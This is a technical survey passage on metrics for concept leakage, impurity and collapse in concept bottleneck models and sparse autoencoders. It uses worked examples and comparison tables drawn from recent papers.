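Real concepts are often correlated, so a score for one can legitimately predict another. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, therefore compare the learned concepts with what the true ones would predict. Their oracle impurity score (OIS) takes four steps:

1. For each learned concept i and each true concept j, train a small network to predict j from the score for i, and record its AUC on test data. With k concepts, this gives a k × k matrix.
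2. Build a second matrix in the same way, but predict each true concept j from the true concept i.
3. Subtract the second matrix from the first, square all the entries, add them up and take the square root.
4. Multiply the result by 2/k, so that the score lies between 0 and 1.

In the opening example, the raw score for A predicts B with an AUC of 0.75, because 0.7 (B absent) is higher than 0.3 (B present). A trained network can learn which of the four values indicate B and reach an AUC of 1. If A and B are independent, the true label for A predicts B with an AUC of 0.5, so the difference is 0.5. If the score for B is pure, this is the only nonzero difference in the matrix, and OIS is 2/2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

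OIS examines one learned concept at a time, so it can miss information that only a combination of scores reveals. The niche impurity score (NIS) covers such cases. For each true concept j, an evaluator does the following:

1. Compute the correlation, ignoring its sign, between j and every learned score.
2. Choose a threshold β, and put all the learned concepts whose correlation exceeds β into the "niche" of j.
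3. Hide the niche, let a small network predict j from the remaining scores, and record the AUC.
4. Repeat this for values of β from 0 to 1, and average the results.

NIS is the average over all concepts. A value of 0.5 means that the scores outside the niche contain no information about the concept, and higher values mean more impurity.

Ordinary errors can also raise NIS. For example, an extractor might leak nothing but give yes-or-no answers that are wrong at random in 10 percent of cases. If each concept is present in half the images, its correlation with the corresponding learned concept is 0.8. Once β exceeds 0.8, the correct learned concept falls outside its own niche, and the AUC rises from 0.5 to 0.9. NIS is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58.

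### Leakage as extra information

Two measures from 2025 use mutual information, which is the reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from knowing another. In symbols, I(a; b) = H(a) − H(a | b), where H(a) is the entropy of a and H(a | b) is the conditional entropy introduced earlier. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish extra information about the label from extra information about other concepts. For a true concept cᵢ, its learned score ĉᵢ and the label y, the concepts-task leakage is

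CTLᵢ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y))

For two concepts i and j, the interconcept leakage is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ) H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ) H(cⱼ)))

The overall CTL score is an average over all concepts, and the overall ICL score is an average over all pairs of concepts. Both compare the learned concepts with the true ones, so correlations in the data do not count as leakage.

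Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure how much the learned concepts add to the true ones:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

They estimate leakage by training one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true and learned concepts. The estimate is the difference between the two classifiers' average errors, measured as negative log-likelihood. In tests on artificial data, the estimates generally fell as they reduced the leaked information. Some estimates were negative, although true leakage cannot be, which shows how much the estimates depend on the classifiers.

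This measure cannot detect leakage between concepts if the true concepts already determine the label, because no uncertainty about the label then remains (H(y | c) = 0). It suits the earlier driving example, where "pedestrian" is missing from the concept list and the "red light" score carries the missing information.

### What the scores detect on the same example

To compare these measures with Cls, let A be "red light" and B be "pedestrian", each present in half of all scenes and independent of the other. The label is "stop" if either is present. The values below are calculated for five invented models that all get every label right, except that the last one needs an inference layer trained on its reversed concepts:

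| What the model does | Cls | OIS | NIS | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives pure and correct scores | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| reveals pedestrians in the score for "red light" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| reports pedestrians as red lights | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.31 | undefined |
| swaps the two names | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| reports the opposite of both concepts | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

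Cls does not detect the leak in the second row, but the other four scores do. However, those four scores do not distinguish a leak from a merge. CTL is the same for both because the score for "red light" alone determines the label. ICL is undefined for the merge because the score for "pedestrian" never changes and so has zero entropy. Cls changes only for the merge, where it shows that the model uses only half of the concept combinations.

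OIS gives the swap its worst possible value because it penalizes learned concepts that don't predict the true concept of the same name. None of the five scores detects the reversed concepts, because a learned concept that is consistently wrong predicts the true concept as well as one that is consistently right. Concept accuracy would detect the reversal.

OIS, CTL and ICL each combine all concepts into one number, so one merged concept in a hundred barely changes the score.

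### Tests on trained models

Parisini and colleagues compared the scores with the effect of correcting concepts by hand. They replaced all the learned concepts with their true values and measured how far the model's accuracy fell below that of an inference layer trained on true concepts. A large gap means the model relied on information that the true concepts do not contain.

In one comparison on computer-generated 3D shapes, two models had perfect concept and label accuracy. They differed only in the weight λ of the concept labels, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. When given the true concepts, the first model kept its perfect label accuracy, while the second model's fell by 67 percentage points. CTL and ICL were clearly higher for the second model. OIS did not reliably distinguish the two, because computing it requires training new networks, and its value changes each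 time.

The researchers then correlated each score with the shortfall. Over eight datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL, from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL and from −0.06 to 0.82 for OIS. On CUB, the bird dataset that Koh and colleagues used, it was 0.72 for CTL, 0.67 for ICL and 0.44 for OIS.

They also tested models that pass on only yes-or-no values and whose two parts are trained independently. They treat these models as free of leakage by construction. CTL and ICL were close to zero for these models, but OIS was not, and NIS was very high. This may be partly because OIS also counts missing information and NIS rises with ordinary errors, as in the calculation above.

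Increasing the weight on the concept labels (λ) reduced leakage, but never to zero. The lowest leakage was higher for logits than for probabilities, and with λ above about 10, training often failed or leakage rose again. Two other causes of leakage persisted even with strong concept supervision. Leakage was higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers removed concepts that the task needs, and in 7 of 9 when a linear inference layer had to learn a non-linear rule.

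Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single score, behaved differently. As concept supervision increased, each vector carried more information about its own concept but also more about the others. The inference layer takes these vectors as input, so more concept labels did not make that input purer.

### Correct scores from the wrong part of the image

OIS and NIS can also miss when a model predicts a concept from the wrong region of an image, a fault unrelated to extra information in the scores. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) examines whether models use the region where the concept appears, comparing models of different depths on a dataset with two objects. The models relied on the wrong region to different degrees, but OIS and NIS indicated no impurity for any of them.

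If a model infers a bird's wing colour from its head, the fault appears only when someone changes the head but not the wing. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* therefore tests models on altered inputs, and describes its measures as complementary to OIS and NIS. Like OIS and NIS, CTL and ICL are computed from scores on unaltered inputs, so they also miss this fault.

### Concept labels from vision-language models

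To save the cost of human annotation, some researchers have a vision-language model, trained on images and text, supply the concept labels. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested what this does to the concepts. They compared five models:

- The standard bottleneck model trains on human annotations.
- "Naïve" trains on the answers of LLaVA, a model that the researchers asked about each concept in each training image.
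- LaBo has no trained extractor. It uses CLIP's measure of similarity between an image and the description of a concept as the score.
- LF-CBM trains an extractor to reproduce such similarities.
- VLG-CBM trains on labels from Grounding DINO, a model that also marks where in the image it found the concept.

All five used the same list of concepts. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they had to predict the annotated gender from 39 concepts such as "bald" or "smiling". On CUB, they had to identify a bird's species from its attributes.

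The quality of the machine labels depended on the dataset. Grounding DINO had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90 on the birds, but only 0.56 and 0.54 on the faces. LLaVA labeled the faces best, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.67.

To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues sorted the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, from weakest to strongest. They trained one linear classifier to predict the label from the true values of the first concept and another to predict it from the learned scores, then did the same for the first two concepts, the first three and so on. Their leakage score is the average amount by which the learned scores gave a higher F1 than the true values, divided by the largest possible average.

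Disentanglement measures whether each learned concept helps to predict only one true concept. A random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) predicts the true concepts from the learned ones, and Pᵢⱼ is the share of learned concept i's importance that goes to true concept j. The score for concept i is

Dᵢ = 1 + sum over j of Pᵢⱼ × logₖ Pᵢⱼ

It is 1 if all the importance goes to one true concept and 0 if it is spread evenly over all k. With two concepts and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.53. The impurity column below uses these importances instead of AUCs, so its values are not comparable with the original OIS:

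| Dataset | Model | Label F1 | Leakage | Disentanglement | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| faces | human labels | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| faces | Naïve | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| faces | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| faces | LF-CBM | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| faces | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| birds | human labels | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| birds | Naïve | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
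| birds | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| birds | LF-CBM | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| birds | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

On the face images, the model trained on human labels had the purest concepts by all three measures, but it still leaked. Debole and colleagues traced most of its leakage to a few concepts, especially "big lips" and "bald". The models trained on machine labels had less pure concepts but predicted gender at least as well.

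The leakage of 0.99 for Naïve is hard to reconcile with its label F1 of 0.95. By the formula, linear classifiers using its scores would need an average F1 of at least 0.99, even though some of them use only one or two concepts and the model itself uses all 39.

On the birds, the order is reversed, and the model trained on human labels leaked most. The lower leakage with machine labels does not mean that they produced better concepts. The leakage score is positive only when the learned concepts predict the species better than the true ones do, and a large enough set of true attributes identifies a bird's species almost perfectly. LF-CBM had a leakage of 0.01 but a disentanglement of only 0.19. Its concept scores carried plenty of information about the species, but they did not match the concepts they were named after.

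The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the models also used different extractors. LaBo was the only model without a network already trained on birds, which Debole and colleagues think explains its low label F1. The fairest comparison is between Naïve and the model with human labels on the face data, because both used the same type of network. Disentanglement was 0.39 with machine labels and 0.74 with human labels.

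VLG-CBM had a disentanglement score of 0.60 on the bird images, where its machine-generated labels were accurate, and 0.21 on the face images, where they were poor.

### Yes-or-no concepts and compressed concepts

The most direct remedy is to convert each score to yes or no before it reaches the inference layer. In the opening example, 0.9 and 0.7 both become "present", so the information about B disappears. However, this conversion cannot separate concepts that the model has merged.

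Yes-or-no concepts can also carry more information than their names suggest if there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues divided images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 with random planes and treated the side each image fell on as a meaningless concept. With 100 such concepts, an inference layer classified digits as odd or even with 78 percent accuracy using yes-or-no values and 92 percent using graded scores.

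Label accuracy is usually lower when concepts are yes-or-no and the inference layer is trained independently. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) report in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* that such a model identified 64.4 percent of the birds correctly, compared with 70.8 percent for a jointly trained model with graded scores.

Their own remedy keeps the existing architectures and adds a penalty on the information that the concepts carry about the input. With X for the input, Z for the extractor's internal representation, C for the concepts and Y for the label, training maximises

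I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β × I(X; C)

The first two terms reward concepts that fit the representation and predict the label. The last discourages the concepts from retaining other details of the image, and β sets its strength. Galliamov and colleagues tested two versions, one that replaces the information terms with a bound that is easier to compute and one that estimates I(X; C) directly. The table shows label accuracy:

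| Dataset and concepts | No penalty | Bound | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| birds (CUB), graded | 0.708 | 0.727 | 0.726 |
| birds (CUB), yes or no | 0.644 | 0.689 | 0.691 |
| animals (AwA2), graded | 0.876 | 0.878 | 0.874 |
| animals (AwA2), yes or no | 0.836 | 0.823 | 0.834 |
| objects (aPY), graded | 0.797 | 0.850 | 0.860 |

Galliamov and colleagues also report substantially lower leakage and better responses to corrected concepts. Leakage can itself raise label accuracy, so the gains in label accuracy are not evidence of lower leakage.

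There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the penalty targets leakage between concepts. In the opening example, the two concepts together carry two bits, one for A and one for B. If A's score also reveals B, the total is still two bits, because B is already in the bottleneck. A penalty on the total therefore doesn't distinguish the leaking model from the pure one. It should work better against information from outside the list of concepts, such as the background of a photograph, but only if that information doesn't help predict the label, because the second term rewards keeping information that does.

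Removing correlations between the learned concepts is not enough to prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, which decorrelates concepts during training, and could still predict each concept from the representations of the others. Two quantities can be uncorrelated and still share information, as a number and its square can.

### Exchanging extractors between models

If two models use the concept "grey legs" in the same way, the inference layer of one should work with the extractor of the other. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested this in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* by training five models independently on the same concepts and labels, then pairing every extractor with every inference layer. A large drop in accuracy means that an inference layer depends on peculiarities of its own extractor.

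On the birds, with full concept supervision (λ = 1), accuracy barely fell, from 70.7 percent for the original models to 70.2 percent after the exchange. The inference layers also identified 99.5 percent of the birds correctly from the true concepts, so they did not need leaked information. Shuffling the concepts reduced accuracy to 0.5 percent, which is chance for 200 species, so the inference layers relied on which concepts were present and not just how many.

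A second experiment used artificial images of coloured shapes, with ten concepts and five classes, and reduced the weight of the concept labels. All figures are percentages:

| λ | Accuracy with own extractor | Accuracy after exchange | Concepts correct | Accuracy with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| 0.1 | 100.0 | 26.1 | 56.6 | 33.8 |
| 0.01 | 99.6 | 20.5 | 51.6 | 23.3 |

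With weak supervision, the exchanged models did little better than guessing among five classes, although the original models were almost perfect. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez call this leakage, but the fourth column points to a more basic fault. The models' concepts were wrong, and in different ways. Every image shows one shape, one colour, one size and one position, so four of the ten concepts are present. A model that always answered "absent" would get 60 percent of them right, which is more than either weakly supervised model did. The exchange would fail in the same way for models that had merely swapped the names of their concepts.

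To keep the extractor from adapting to a single inference layer, the researchers trained it with five at once and hid a random fifth of the concepts from each. At λ = 0.1, this raised accuracy after the exchange from 26 to 49 percent. At λ = 0.01, accuracy rose only from 21 to 27 percent, so the method did not replace concept labels. Also penalizing reliance on unreliable concepts added about two percentage points in both cases, but lowered accuracy on the birds.

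Models can pass the test even if their concepts are impure. Models trained on the same images can learn the same shortcut, such as inferring wing colour from the species, which would make their extractors interchangeable. Debole and colleagues found some leakage in a bird model trained with human labels.

The average over all birds also hides disagreements about single images. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five extractors gave "grey legs" scores of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The model misidentified it as a shiny cowbird, another dark species, and leg colour was one of the largest sources of uncertainty in that prediction.

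## Sparse activation: what it changes and what it does not

Many researchers try to make concepts clearer by making a model sparse, so that only a few concepts explain each decision. "Sparse" can mean three different things:

- **Over a dataset:** the model uses only a few of its concept values. This is concept collapse, and Cls measures it.
- **Per input:** only a few concepts are active for any one input, meaning that their scores are clearly above zero.
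- **Per label:** each label depends on only a few concepts, because most weights in the inference layer are zero.

### One active concept per input

Take driving scenes that each contain exactly one of four reasons to stop. An invented extractor gives them these scores:

| True concept | "red light" | "stop sign" | "car" | "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red light | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop sign | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
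| car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only one concept is active in each scene, so every explanation is as short as possible. But the same concept is active every time, so Cls is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, the maximum for four values.

A second extractor activates all four concepts in every scene:

| True concept | "red light" | "stop sign" | "car" | "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red light | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
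| stop sign | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| car | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| pedestrian | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If an evaluator takes the highest score as the model's answer, every concept is right and Cls is 0.

Suppose both extractors output only zeros on a clear road. With the first extractor, the inference layer needs only one weight, on "red light", to predict "stop" correctly. One weight is also enough with the second extractor, because its "red light" score is at least 0.2 whenever there is any reason to stop. This is leakage, and the sparse inference layer does not prevent it. If the second extractor passed on only its highest-scoring concept, the layer would need all four weights. A preference for few weights can therefore favour an extractor that merges concepts.

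### How the entropy term works

The entropy term mentioned in several earlier experiments targets sparsity over the dataset. Marconato and colleagues list entropy maximisation among the known strategies against reasoning shortcuts. For DeepProbLog, the extractor gives each image a probability for every concept value. The term first averages these probabilities over a batch, the group of examples that the model processes in one training step:

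p̄(c) = (1/N) × sum of p(c | image) over the N images in the batch

One common form of the penalty is then

1 − H(p̄) / log₂ m

where H is the entropy in bits and m is the number of concept values. The penalty is 0 if the model uses all values equally often across the batch, and 1 if it always uses the same one. Training adds it to the label loss with a chosen weight.

Because the term looks only at the average, it doesn't require the model to be uncertain about any single image. The following values are calculated for the digit-addition task with 16 training pairs, assuming that the pairs are equally frequent and that the batch contains all of them:

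| What the extractor does | Entropy for one image | Entropy of the average | Sums | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reduces the ten digits to 3, 5 and 7 | 0 | 1.56 | all right | all wrong |
| reads every digit correctly | 0 | 3.25 | all right | all right |
| exchanges even and odd digits | 0 | 3.25 | all right | all wrong |
| gives all ten digits a probability of 0.1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | no better than guessing | no better than guessing |

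The first three extractors assign all probability to one concept for each digit in every image, so each has one active concept per digit. The label loss is the same for all three, but the entropy term favours the second and third over the first. The entropy term is equal for those two, because exchanging the digits doesn't change how often the model uses each one on average.

The correct extractor doesn't reach the maximum of log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, because some digits occur twice as often as others in the training pairs. The difference is negligible here but matters for rare concepts. For example, an extractor that perfectly reproduced the 116 pedestrian labels in the BDD-OIA training set would have an average entropy of 0.06 bits, out of a possible 1 bit. To reach the maximum, it would have to report a pedestrian in half of all images, so an entropy term applied to this concept would reward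 false pedestrian detections.

### What the entropy term did to merging

In the digit-addition experiments of *Right for the Right Reasons*, the term alone nearly ended merging in Logic Tensor Networks but not in DeepProbLog. Logic Tensor Networks reached a concept F1 of 0.55, about what one would expect if half the runs had ended with the correct digits and the other half with even and odd digits exchanged.

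DeepProbLog may have had trouble leaving a merged solution. In the solution with three digits, the learned value for 6 is 3, and in the next solution on the way to the correct digits it is 4. The other even digits also have to change by one. Suppose the extractor is halfway between the two solutions and, for every digit, gives each solution's value a probability of one half. Because DeepProbLog treats the two digits of a pair as independent, half of the probability goes to readings that take one digit's value from each solution. For 0 + 6, the four equally likely readings are 3 + 3 = 6, 2 + 4 = 6, 3 + 4 = 7 and 2 + 3 = 5. The correct sum therefore has a probability of only 0.5, which raises the label loss from 0 to 0.69. Unless the entropy term outweighs this increase, the loss does not push training toward the next solution.

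For the bottleneck model, the term hardly reduced merging when the labels showed only whether the sum was odd or even, but it greatly improved digit predictions on ordinary addition. In ordinary addition, the labels already determined the digits up to renaming, and the term helped training find them.

### Sparse autoencoders in language models

The most extensive evidence on per-input sparsity comes from language models. Their neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations of one layer as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. It is trained to reconstruct the original activations from this list. Researchers hope that each number will stand for a single concept.

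Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, tested this on Gemma-2-2B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Their concepts were the classes of five text datasets, such as parts of speech or news topics. They found the 80 neurons with the highest average activation for each concept and measured how many all the concepts had in common. For the four parts of speech, the overlap fell from about 38 percent in Gemma itself to about 18 percent in an autoencoder with 16,000 neurons.

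They also wanted to know whether a shared neuron responds differently to each concept. For a neuron and k concepts, let fᵢ be the distribution of its activations on inputs with concept i. Its separability is

√((H(average of the fᵢ) − average of the H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k)

A neuron's score is 0 if it responds in the same way to every concept and 1 if the distributions never overlap. The overall score is the average over all neurons.

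Fereidouni and colleagues tested whether separable concepts are easier to control by trying to erase one concept at a time. Their method, APP, estimates the probability that an activation came from the target concept and reduces the activation by that proportion. If the probability is 0.75, a quarter of the activation remains. They then measured how much accuracy fell for the target concept and subtracted the average fall for the other concepts.

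Each cell below gives separability, then this difference in accuracy, for Gemma:

| Representation | Active neurons per input | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopedia topics | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma itself | – | 0.34 / 0.22 | 0.37 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.05 | 0.41 / 0.11 | 0.31 / 0.08 |
| 16,000 neurons | 285 | 0.43 / 0.38 | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.39 / 0.21 | 0.54 / 0.27 | 0.51 / 0.42 |
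| 16,000 neurons | 116 | 0.54 / 0.22 | 0.65 / 0.58 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.62 / 0.31 | 0.58 / 0.38 |
| 65,000 neurons | 197 | 0.55 / 0.35 | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.41 / 0.25 | 0.64 / 0.36 | 0.54 / 0.53 |
| 65,000 neurons | 93 | 0.60 / 0.30 | 0.71 / 0.60 | 0.45 / 0.23 | 0.68 / 0.40 | 0.62 / 0.51 |

In all ten comparisons between autoencoders of the same size, the sparser one had higher separability. But with APP it allowed more selective erasure in only three of the ten, and with AURA, another erasure method, in six. APP did less harm to the model's general ability to predict text when used with the sparser autoencoder in eight of the ten.

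Across both language models, Fereidouni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between separability and the average selectivity of four partial erasure methods. The correlation includes the large difference between the original models and their autoencoders, so it doesn't establish that more sparsity helps once a model has an autoencoder.

The separability score also has weaknesses as a measure of pure concepts. A neuron that responded with a strength of 1 to sport, 2 to business, 3 to world news and 4 to technology would have a separability score of 1, although it responds to all four. Such a neuron resembles a leaking concept score in a bottleneck model. For a headline about Microsoft and Dell winning an Air Force contract, three neurons that Fereidouni and colleagues examined had activations typical of business news, but shifted towards those for technology.

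The other weakness could directly favour sparse models. Fereidouni and colleagues assign a separability of 1 to any neuron that is active for only one concept. A neuron that fires on just two random inputs from four equally frequent classes has a one in four chance of scoring 1 by accident. The less often neurons fire, the more of them will score 1 without representing anything. The researchers describe a minimum firing rate for their erasure tests but not for the separability score.

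They did not measure Cls. That would require first matching the autoencoder's neurons, which have no names, to concepts. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem for image models by naming some of the autoencoder's units and training them on labels that record whether a concept is present and where it is in the image. On photographs of faces, these units reconstructed the face better than the background, and in one layer the background error was 1.47 times the face error. For concept embeddings trained without location labels, the ratio was 1.02. The comparison doesn't show whether sparsity contributed, because the location labels alone could explain the difference.

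### Feature absorption

A sparsity penalty can also shift a concept away from its intended meaning. When one concept implies another, the penalty can make the specific concept take over part of the general one, an effect called feature absorption.

For example, every ambulance is a vehicle. Suppose a network represents "vehicle" and "ambulance" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, v and a. An ordinary car produces the activation v, and an ambulance produces v + a. An autoencoder with two features of length 1 can reconstruct both perfectly in two ways:

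| Second feature | Features active for a car | Features active for an ambulance | Sum of activations for an ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | vehicle | vehicle and ambulance | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| (v + a)/√2 | vehicle | ambulance | √2 = 1.41 |

In both cases, the first feature is v. The second solution has the lower sparsity penalty, whether the penalty counts active features or sums their activations. But its "vehicle" feature does not activate for any ambulance. A user who reads the features would conclude that this one means "vehicle" and would not expect it to miss ambulances.

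Absorption can occur without merging any concepts. The two features still give different outputs for a car and an ambulance, so Cls can stay at 0. Concept F1 would reveal the fault, because recall for "vehicle" falls by the share of vehicles that are ambulances. Separability could even improve if "car" and "ambulance" are among the concepts tested, because a feature that responds equally to both scores low, whereas one that responds only to cars scores 1.

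### Activation and exclusivity penalties

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (*Gated Concept Adapters*, 2026) train sparse concepts as part of a text classifier. They attach a small module to each selected layer of a pretrained language model. The module turns each word's representation into concept activations, a learned gate reduces some of them, and the classifier predicts the label from the resulting activations. For emotion recognition, they used 56 concepts in each of 12 layers, 672 in total. They train the concepts without concept labels and use language models to suggest names afterwards.

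Two of the penalties in training concern per-input sparsity. The activation penalty is the average size of the concept activations, ignoring their sign. The exclusivity penalty depends on how the activations are distributed. It divides each activation's size by their total, which gives shares pⱼ that add up to 1, and then computes the entropy of these shares:

−(sum of pⱼ × ln pⱼ over all concepts)

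With four concepts, the activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have an activation penalty of 1, but the exclusivity penalty is 0 for the first and 1.39 for the second. Halving all the activations halves the activation penalty but does not change the exclusivity penalty.

The exclusivity penalty lowers the entropy for each input, while the entropy term used with DeepProbLog raises the entropy of the average over a batch. A model can satisfy both by using one concept per input and different concepts for different inputs. But with the exclusivity penalty alone, an extractor that labels every reason to stop as a red light gets a perfect score.

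Ranjbar and colleagues removed the penalties one at a time on the emotion task, with five runs for each version. The second column below gives the share of the total activation that falls on the top ten concepts. Redundancy is the average correlation between concepts, ignoring its sign:

| Training | Share of top ten | Redundancy | Label F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| label loss only | 0.068 | 0.250 | 0.450 |
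| selected penalties | 0.130 | 0.208 | 0.453 |
| without the activation penalty | 0.076 | 0.228 | 0.455 |
| without the exclusivity penalty | 0.120 | 0.214 | 0.462 |
| with an added usage-diversity penalty | 0.162 | 0.202 | 0.442 |

The activation penalty accounts for most of the concentration. Without it, the share of the top ten concepts falls almost to what it is in a model with no penalties. The exclusivity penalty had little effect, perhaps because its weight was low. Differences in label F1 are about as large as the variation between runs.

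Sparser activation also came with slightly less redundancy. Removing the activation penalty raised redundancy more than removing the penalty designed to reduce correlations between concepts, which raised it to 0.220. In a separate test with three runs, increasing all the penalties by half raised the share of the top ten from 0.130 to 0.166 and lowered redundancy from 0.209 to 0.189.

The usage-diversity penalty in the last row counteracts collapse over the dataset. It requires inputs with the same label to use a variety of concepts on average, and penalises pairs of inputs that use nearly the same concepts. Ranjbar and colleagues kept the penalty for news topics but left it out of their final emotion model because different emotions often share evidence.

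A comparison on news topics shows that concentration and redundancy can rise together:

| Model | Share of top ten | Redundancy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| same modules, label loss only | 0.103 | 0.453 | 0.941 |
| Gated Concept Adapters | 0.499 | 0.204 | 0.944 |
| HI-Concept | 0.998 | 0.671 | 0.947 |

HI-Concept, an earlier method that selects concepts with a high impact on the prediction, has the most concentrated activation and the most redundant concepts. Its top ten concepts carry nearly all the activation but largely repeat one another. The share carried by the top ten depends on how many concepts a model has, so the comparison between methods is only approximate.

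Ranjbar and colleagues do not report Cls, and they had no annotated concepts from which to compute concept F1. Redundancy cannot replace these metrics because it can miss collapse. If a model classifies every pedestrian as a red light, for example, its "pedestrian" score never changes, so that score has no correlation with any other and adds nothing to the measured redundancy.

### A limit on concepts per label

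Sparsity in the inference layer is the third kind. Its purpose is to keep explanations short, but Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, also use it against leakage. They start from a theorem about concepts that mean nothing at all. Suppose a network describes each image by d numbers, and each of k "concepts" is a random weighted sum of these numbers. A linear inference layer on top of the random concepts can then imitate any linear classifier trained on the original numbers. The average squared error of the best imitation is at most

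λ × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

where w contains the weights of the original classifier and λ is the largest variance of the representation in any direction. With at least d random concepts, the inference layer can undo the random mixing and recover the original description completely. High label accuracy is therefore no evidence that concepts have meaning.

Srivastava and colleagues propose to limit how many concepts each label can use. Their number of effective concepts (NEC) is

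NEC = (number of non-zero weights in the inference layer) / (number of labels)

To reach a chosen NEC, they train the inference layer with a penalty on its weights, relax the penalty step by step until the layer has about the right number of non-zero weights, and remove the smallest ones if there are still too many. They then compare models at an NEC of 5, few enough for a person to inspect. The table shows label accuracy in percent:

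| Images and underlying network | Random concepts, NEC 5 | LF-CBM, NEC 5 | VLG-CBM, NEC 5 | Random concepts, average for NEC 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten everyday classes (CIFAR10), CLIP | 68 | 84 | 89 | 77 |
| 200 bird species (CUB), CLIP | 25 | 31 | 60 | 40 |
| 200 bird species (CUB), ResNet-18 | 69 | 54 | 76 | 73 |
| 1,000 object classes (ImageNet), CLIP | 18 | 53 | 60 | 40 |

Limiting the number of concepts per label lowers the accuracy of random concepts, as intended, but doesn't eliminate leakage. With ResNet-18, a model using random concepts still identified 69 percent of the birds, more than LF-CBM did with named concepts. If ResNet-18 had already learned to recognise bird species, even random mixtures of its features would carry much of the information needed.

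So much remains partly because the limit applies to each label separately. With 200 species and an NEC of 5, the inference layer has 1,000 non-zero weights, enough to involve all 512 random concepts. The model compares all 200 scores to choose a species, so its decision can depend on far more than the five concepts shown in the explanation.

A model can also reach an NEC of 5 by having only five concepts and using them all for every label. Srivastava and colleagues restricted LM4CV, another bottleneck model, in this way. With CLIP, LM4CV identified 4 percent of the birds, while a model with random concepts that could differ between labels identified 25 percent. The two models have the same NEC but very different sparsity over the dataset.

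The limit works best against leakage spread thinly over many concepts. Debole and colleagues found that almost every concept in LaBo leaked a little on photographs of faces. But the model trained on human labels leaked mainly through a few concepts, and a low NEC won't help if the inference layer keeps them. VLG-CBM itself leaked heavily on the same photographs.

The limit does make short explanations more accurate. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each species in bird models that had no such limit. This changed 49 percent of LF-CBM's predictions and 81 percent of LaBo's, so their five leading concepts had not explained those decisions. Only 0.12 percent of predictions changed for VLG-CBM, which was trained with an NEC of 5.

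Srivastava and colleagues do not report Cls, and a model that merges concepts can still have a low NEC. In the driving example, an extractor that classifies pedestrians as red lights needs only one concept for "stop", while a correct extractor needs two. VLG-CBM finishes training its extractor on concept labels before it trains the sparse inference layer, so the penalty on the weights can't cause such a merge. If a model's two parts are trained together, the same penalty can favor merging the two concepts.
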